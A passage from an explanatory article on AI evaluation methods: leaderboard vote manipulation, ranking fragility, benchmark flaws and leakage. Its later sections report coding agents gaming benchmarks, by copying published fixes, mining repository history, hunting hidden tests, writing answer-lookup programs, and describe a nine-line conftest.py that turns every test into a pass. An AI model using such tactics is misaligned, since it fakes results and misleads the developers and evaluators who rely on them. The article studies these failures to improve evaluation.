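The third defence discards surprising votes, whoever cast them. If past ratings give one model more than a 70% chance of winning and it loses, the vote doesn't count. The target still rose by six or seven places, compared with about ten under a much looser filter. This defence also distorts honest results. If a model truly wins 75% of its matches against a weaker one, it would lose 25 out of 100, and the filter would discard all 25 losses, leaving it with a 100% win rate.

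Adjusting for style doesn't stop fake votes from working either. On a version of the leaderboard adjusted for length, they still raised the targeted models by about four places on average.

Making fake votes expensive to cast is more promising. When the Google study began, Arena already had bot protection, limits on how quickly users could vote and a system for detecting malicious ones. The researchers worked with its developers to add further measures, including logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports that Arena also compares the votes from each internet address with past voting patterns. An attacker trying to change rankings near the top may need tens of thousands of prompts, and each extra check adds to the cost.

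Arena told the Google team in January 2025 that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. That is mildly reassuring, but Arena would be least likely to notice a careful attack. Both simulations were offline, so neither measured how well Arena's safeguards work together on the live site.

Careless votes can also distort rankings. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* found that replacing 10% of votes with random ones could move models by up to five places, according to a summary in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Logins and bot checks don't stop real people from voting without reading the responses.

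### How few votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues also tested how much a ranking depends on individual votes, with no attacker involved. They searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first, then refitted the ratings without those votes to confirm the change.

| Leaderboard | Votes in the data | Removals that changed first place |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, general chat | 57,477 | 2 |
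| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 18 |
| Arena, search | 24,469 | 61 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 |

On the general list, removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th, and upsets like these move ratings the most.

This is a worst case, because the search picked the most influential votes. Removing two at random would rarely change the order. Basketball ratings were also sensitive, with 17 of 109,892 games deciding which team came first. The GPT-4 result mainly means that the two versions were practically tied, which a reader could have guessed if their margins of error overlapped. But Huang and colleagues found that rankings based on those margins could change too. In some cases, removing a few votes turned a model's sole first place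 into a shared one.

An attacker can't delete votes, but adding a few could have a similar effect when two models are this close. The Google simulation used 696 votes, but the gap there was wider.

Rankings from MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions, were much more stable. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because of its questions and expert judges. But MT-bench compared only six models, and wider gaps between them would also stabilise the rankings. Switching from human to AI judges did not consistently make rankings more stable.

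They recommend asking voters how confident they are, choosing questions that better separate strong models, and checking the quality of votes. They also suggest running their test before publishing a ranking. The test took under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes, so it is practical for anyone running a tournament. If removing a few votes changes the winner, it is safer to report a tie or collect more comparisons between the leaders.

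## Choosing between ratings and fixed benchmarks

A fixed benchmark scores each model separately on a set list of tasks, using a set scoring rule and no voters. When a program does the marking, flattery and fake votes cannot raise the score. But developers can optimise against a benchmark too, and a model can sometimes pass a task without doing the work.

| | Head-to-head rating | Fixed benchmark |
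|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How often a judge prefers one competitor's work to another's | How many tasks a model passes |
| Answer key | Not needed | Needed, or else a test or marking scheme |
| Ceiling | None on the scale, but the judge must be able to see the difference | 100%, or less if some tasks are faulty |
| Comparison over time | Difficult, because the pool, the judges and their questions change | Easy if the tasks and the test set-up stay the same |
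| Cost | New verdicts for every new competitor | Expensive to build, usually cheap to mark |
| Leakage into training | Fresh questions limit it, but developers can learn what judges like | Serious once the tasks or answers are public |
| Typical gaming | Appealing style, many private versions, fake votes | Training on the tasks, looking up answers, tampering with the tests |

### Two small gaps

Two models that score 97% and 98% on a benchmark of 500 tasks differ by five tasks. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. Telling a real one-point gap from luck with the usual 95% confidence would take around 1,900 tasks, or somewhat fewer if both models tend to fail the same tasks.

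Users may still see a clear difference between these models, because their requests are harder or more varied than the benchmark's tasks. If they choose one model's answers 60% of the time, which is a lead of about 70 rating points, 200 votes are enough to show that the preference is real. The votes alone can't show whether the preferred answers are more accurate or only more pleasant to read.

Now take two models 15 rating points apart, which win about 52% and 48% of their matches against each other. Suppose the judge always prefers a right answer to a wrong one and tosses a coin when both are right or both are wrong. If the models are right with probabilities p and q, the better one wins

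½ + (p − q)/2

of the time. A four-point difference in accuracy therefore gives a 52% win rate, whether the models are right 94% and 90% of the time or 14% and 10%. We can't tell from the rating which of these is true, and for most uses that matters far more than which model is ahead.

### Near the ceiling

Leading models now come close to full marks on some very hard benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of maths problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzles. Neither benchmark leaves much room to show that a later model is better.

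The ARC-AGI-3 figure also depends on the software that connects the model to the puzzles. According to the news site EconoTimes (2026), the foundation that runs the benchmark recorded 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with a version adapted to the provider. Anyone comparing Astra with another model needs scores from the same set-up.

Flaws in the benchmark cause some of the remaining failures. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, asks a model to fix bugs that developers have already fixed in public code, then tests the model's fixes. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and leakage into training data, and recommends a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, says leading models could reproduce the reference fixes from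 memory.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after auditing the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 as broken (27% of all 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34%).

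Some faults raise scores and others lower them. Some tests reject correct work because they check for details that aren't in the prompt, while others are so lax that an incomplete fix passes. Some prompts leave out a requirement or point the model towards the wrong behaviour.

The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers judged 66% of the tasks sound and found lax tests to be the main fault in another 9%. A model that passed all of these would score about 75%, so at least five points must have come from the remaining tasks, where correct work can fail or the prompt is inadequate. A model could pass some of those by luck, by following the conventions of the surrounding code, or by having memorised the original fix.

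In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with the audit results, any requirements that appear only in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. At present, readers often can't judge a benchmark's quality. The research group Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

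### Looking up the fix

Answers can leak during a test as well as during training. If a task comes from a public code repository, an agent with internet access can look for the published fix. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how often this happens. An automated auditor at Cursor, working without the pass/fail results, read the records of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at all 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks. In 57% of the attempts, the model found the accepted fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the repository's stored history for the later change that fixed the bug. The model had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts.

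Jain then reran the benchmark with the history removed and network access limited to a list of sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a percentage point.

Copied fixes accounted for about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points, but closing off the sources lowered its score by only 14. The model could therefore pass most of those tasks without looking up the answer. It may still have remembered some fixes from training, which a closed network can't prevent. The restrictions may also have blocked legitimate help, such as online documentation, so the 14-point drop is only a rough measure of cheating.

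The order of the models changed too. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Jain compared 18 combinations of model and effort setting.

| Model and effort setting | Usual access | Restricted access | Place among 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, maximum | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1st, then 1st |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 9th, then 18th |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.8% | 74.4% | 11th, then 13th |
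| Opus 4.6, maximum | 76.3% | 76.1% | 15th, then 8th |

Cursor has its own benchmark, built on private code, so it gains if customers distrust the public ones. But its own model lost the most on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the result more credible.

Other evaluators restrict access differently. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a test with no network access and no history after the date of the bug report. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes moving the history to a hidden folder and blocking GitHub, which hosts most of the code. The second approach is weaker, as the center partly acknowledges. One agent in Jain's study found the hidden tests and the reference fix on a web page that copied the benchmark, and blocking GitHub alone might not have stopped it.

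Models may also find a hidden folder. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading models unseen problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak. Nearly all the models still tried to recover it, mostly on the hardest problems. They searched the repository's history, then its underlying storage, and then the rest of the file system for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. Gui argues that models learn this habit in training environments that leak answers.

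A benchmark built from private code has no public source for models to train on. In early results from Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on public code and 14.9% on private commercial code, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. The private tasks may have been harder, but the models' ranking also reversed, so a company choosing between them for its own code could have chosen wrongly from the public scores.

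### Full marks without solving a task

An agent can also raise its score by attacking the scoring software. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that tests for this by having a coding agent audit a benchmark. The coding agent first works out how the scoring runs and where it handles anything that a model can change. It then looks for eight kinds of flaw, such as answers stored where the model can reach them, and writes a program that tries to score as highly as possible without doing the tasks. The program must start the benchmark in the official way and may use only information and actions available to a model under test.

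A model can exploit SWE-bench by adding a nine-line file. The benchmark applies the model's changes to the code and runs the tests in the same container. Before testing, it restores the official test files but leaves any new files in place. PyTest, the program that runs the tests, automatically loads a settings file called conftest.py, so a model can add a file with that name that changes every test result to a pass.

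Wang and colleagues audited ten popular agent benchmarks and found 219 flaws. BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, without solving any tasks. It scored below 90% on the tenth, AgentBench. Most flaws affected either one task or all of them, and a single flaw that affects every task is enough to make the whole score meaningless.

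Patching the flaws stopped nearly all the original attacks, but BenchJack then found new ones. A round of patches cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds brought the share below 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. The other benchmarks had deeper problems, such as running the agent and the scoring program in the same process, and need a new design.

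Zero here means this attacker found nothing more. The same coding tool, Claude Code, ran both the attacks and the repairs, so it may have overlooked the same flaws in both roles. The audit also measures what a model could do, and most published scores probably don't come from attacks like these, though some do involve cheating. Wang and colleagues cite the model IQuest-Coder-V1, which got about a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers by copying fixes from the repository's history.

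### Visible and hidden tests

Even with secure scoring software, visible tests can miss faults, as they did with interval merging. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measure this with 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. Hidden tests then combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, and a hidden test may need all three in one query. The measure is

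gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

The reference program for each task passes both sets, so a gap of zero is always possible.

Every leading agent scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code's gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points under each of three search methods. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000, meaning that a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, but Gozel rightly calls the fit weak, since size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

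Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, which is too broad. One agent cheated by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. But a gap can also appear when an agent writes each feature honestly and fails to make them work together. The visible score misleads the developer in both cases, though the remedies differ.

Longer searches did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. One search method, like best-of-N selection, keeps the program with the best visible score so far. It gave the largest gap of the three methods with OpenAI's Codex, but did better than a tree search with another agent, OpenCode. A benchmark score used to choose between versions can therefore be exploited in the same way as a judge's rating, so it also needs a held-out check.

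### Scoring the same work both ways

Some evaluations use both kinds of measurement. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Hypo-Eval, which tests whether models can suggest explanations for incomplete evidence, such as the facts of an industrial accident before anyone knew the cause. Fifteen models worked on 988 cases in six fields. A language model compared their hypotheses in pairs, judging each pair in both orders, and also scored each answer from 1 to 5 on criteria such as insight and support from the evidence.

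Within each field, the ratings spanned 345 to 490 points, while the average scores spanned less than one point. Zhong and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparison separates models 430 to 725 times more finely than average scores do. That ratio means nothing, because the units are arbitrary. Multiplying every rating by ten would make the ratio ten times larger without distinguishing the models any better. A fair comparison would divide each spread by its margin of error.

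There is better evidence that the scores were too coarse. In the scientific fields, 95 to 98% of scores were 4 or higher, so the judge rarely used the lower part of the scale. The two methods also agreed on the order of only 76 to 91% of pairs of models, depending on the field.

Experts then made 1,500 pairwise comparisons. The resulting order of the models matched the judge's on about 95% of pairs overall, but only 77% in biomedicine. This supports using the judge for an overall ranking, but it doesn't show that pairwise verdicts are closer to expert opinion than scores are. The experts also judged in pairs, and nobody compared their verdicts with the scores.

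Zhong and colleagues use the ratings to rank models and the scores to show where each model is weak. The scores also give some idea of absolute quality, which a ranking doesn't, since the top model in a poor field may still be poor. But if the judge gives nearly every model a 4, an average above 4 is weak evidence of good work.

### Comparing AI work with a professional's

We learn more about quality from a comparison when one of the competitors is a known standard. In OpenAI's GDPval, experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's on realistic tasks from many occupations, without knowing which is which. A later version by the firm Artificial Analysis, GDPval-AA, uses a language model to compare the outputs of different AI systems and converts the results into Elo ratings. Adding a new model is then much cheaper, but its rating is again only relative to the other models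 in the pool, and it depends on an AI judge.

For the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare an AI's work on real freelance projects, such as architecture, video and data analysis, with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5% when the index launched. Anthropic's Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%.

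The professional's work stays the same, so the percentage can't rise just because weak competitors have entered. The percentage is also easy to interpret, since a client would still do better with the professional on about 84% of these projects. However, the newer models had better supporting software, so not all of the improvement came from the models themselves.

The choice of tasks still affects the result. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. They built a rival benchmark of 206 tasks from fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. Their choice makes sense for tracking the most advanced uses of AI, but GDPval's is better for estimating effects across the economy.

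### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

One way around the ceiling is to combine easy and hard benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When α is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with a benchmark in place of one competitor. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and α sets how quickly the score rises as capability increases. As with ratings, only differences matter, so the researchers fix one benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 then gives a predicted WinoGrande score of 83%, and GPT-5's 2.65 gives 93%.

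The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, if other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions had an average R² of 0.71. The difficulty of a new benchmark is much less certain, because hardly any model has done well on it yet.

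A single capability number can't represent a model that is strong in one area and weak in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same method on a different scale, has the same problem with newer models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but on software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164.

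Combining benchmarks doesn't fix their flaws either. If every model can look up the answers to one benchmark, the fit will underestimate that benchmark's difficulty. If only some models look them up, the fit will overestimate those models' capability.

### Real work, graded by hand

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested how well benchmarks predict useful work by giving six models 11 of its own tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. It graded the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

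Their successors did not score equally in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are nearly equal at the top of Epoch's index. None of the six models in this round met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task.

A gap of 17 points is large, but this kind of test has few tasks. In a set of 11, a single task on which one model got full marks and the other got none would shift the gap by nine points. The tasks also come from one research organisation, so a law firm or hospital might rank the models differently. Still, the study is good evidence that two models with nearly the same index score can perform very differently on a particular job.

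Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how well models do real work. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for them. Real work also requires a model to gather context and use several tools. Hong and colleagues also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason for caution about replacing the human graders with AI.

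### Which instrument for which decision

| Decision | Suitable measurement | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Which of several drafts to keep | Pairwise tournament with a judge that has passed an audit | The winner may still be bad |
| Which assistant staff prefer | Blind votes by those staff on their own requests | Popular answers may be wrong |
| Which model to use for coding | Hidden tests on private code, with restricted access | The tests may miss faults or reject good work |
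| Whether an optimising loop still helps | Held-out tasks, or blind expert comparisons with the original | Repeated use makes the check less independent |
| Whether a model can do a job unsupervised | Real tasks with a pass mark set in advance, graded by experts | Too few tasks to reveal rare failures |
| How fast AI is improving overall | An index of many benchmarks | One number hides uneven abilities |

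When a task has both a correctness test and matters of taste, it is better to apply the test before comparing candidates. Suppose a model writes 16 programs, eight of them correct, and the tests pass every correct program and 10% of the wrong ones. On average, 8.8 programs remain, and 91% of them are correct. A judge can then choose the most readable one.

If the judge instead chose the most readable of all 16 programs, and readability had nothing to do with correctness, its choice would be correct only half the time. Testing that choice could show that it was bad but wouldn't provide a better one. After either procedure, the final program still needs to be checked with a fresh set of hidden tests, like the unused invoices in the earlier example.
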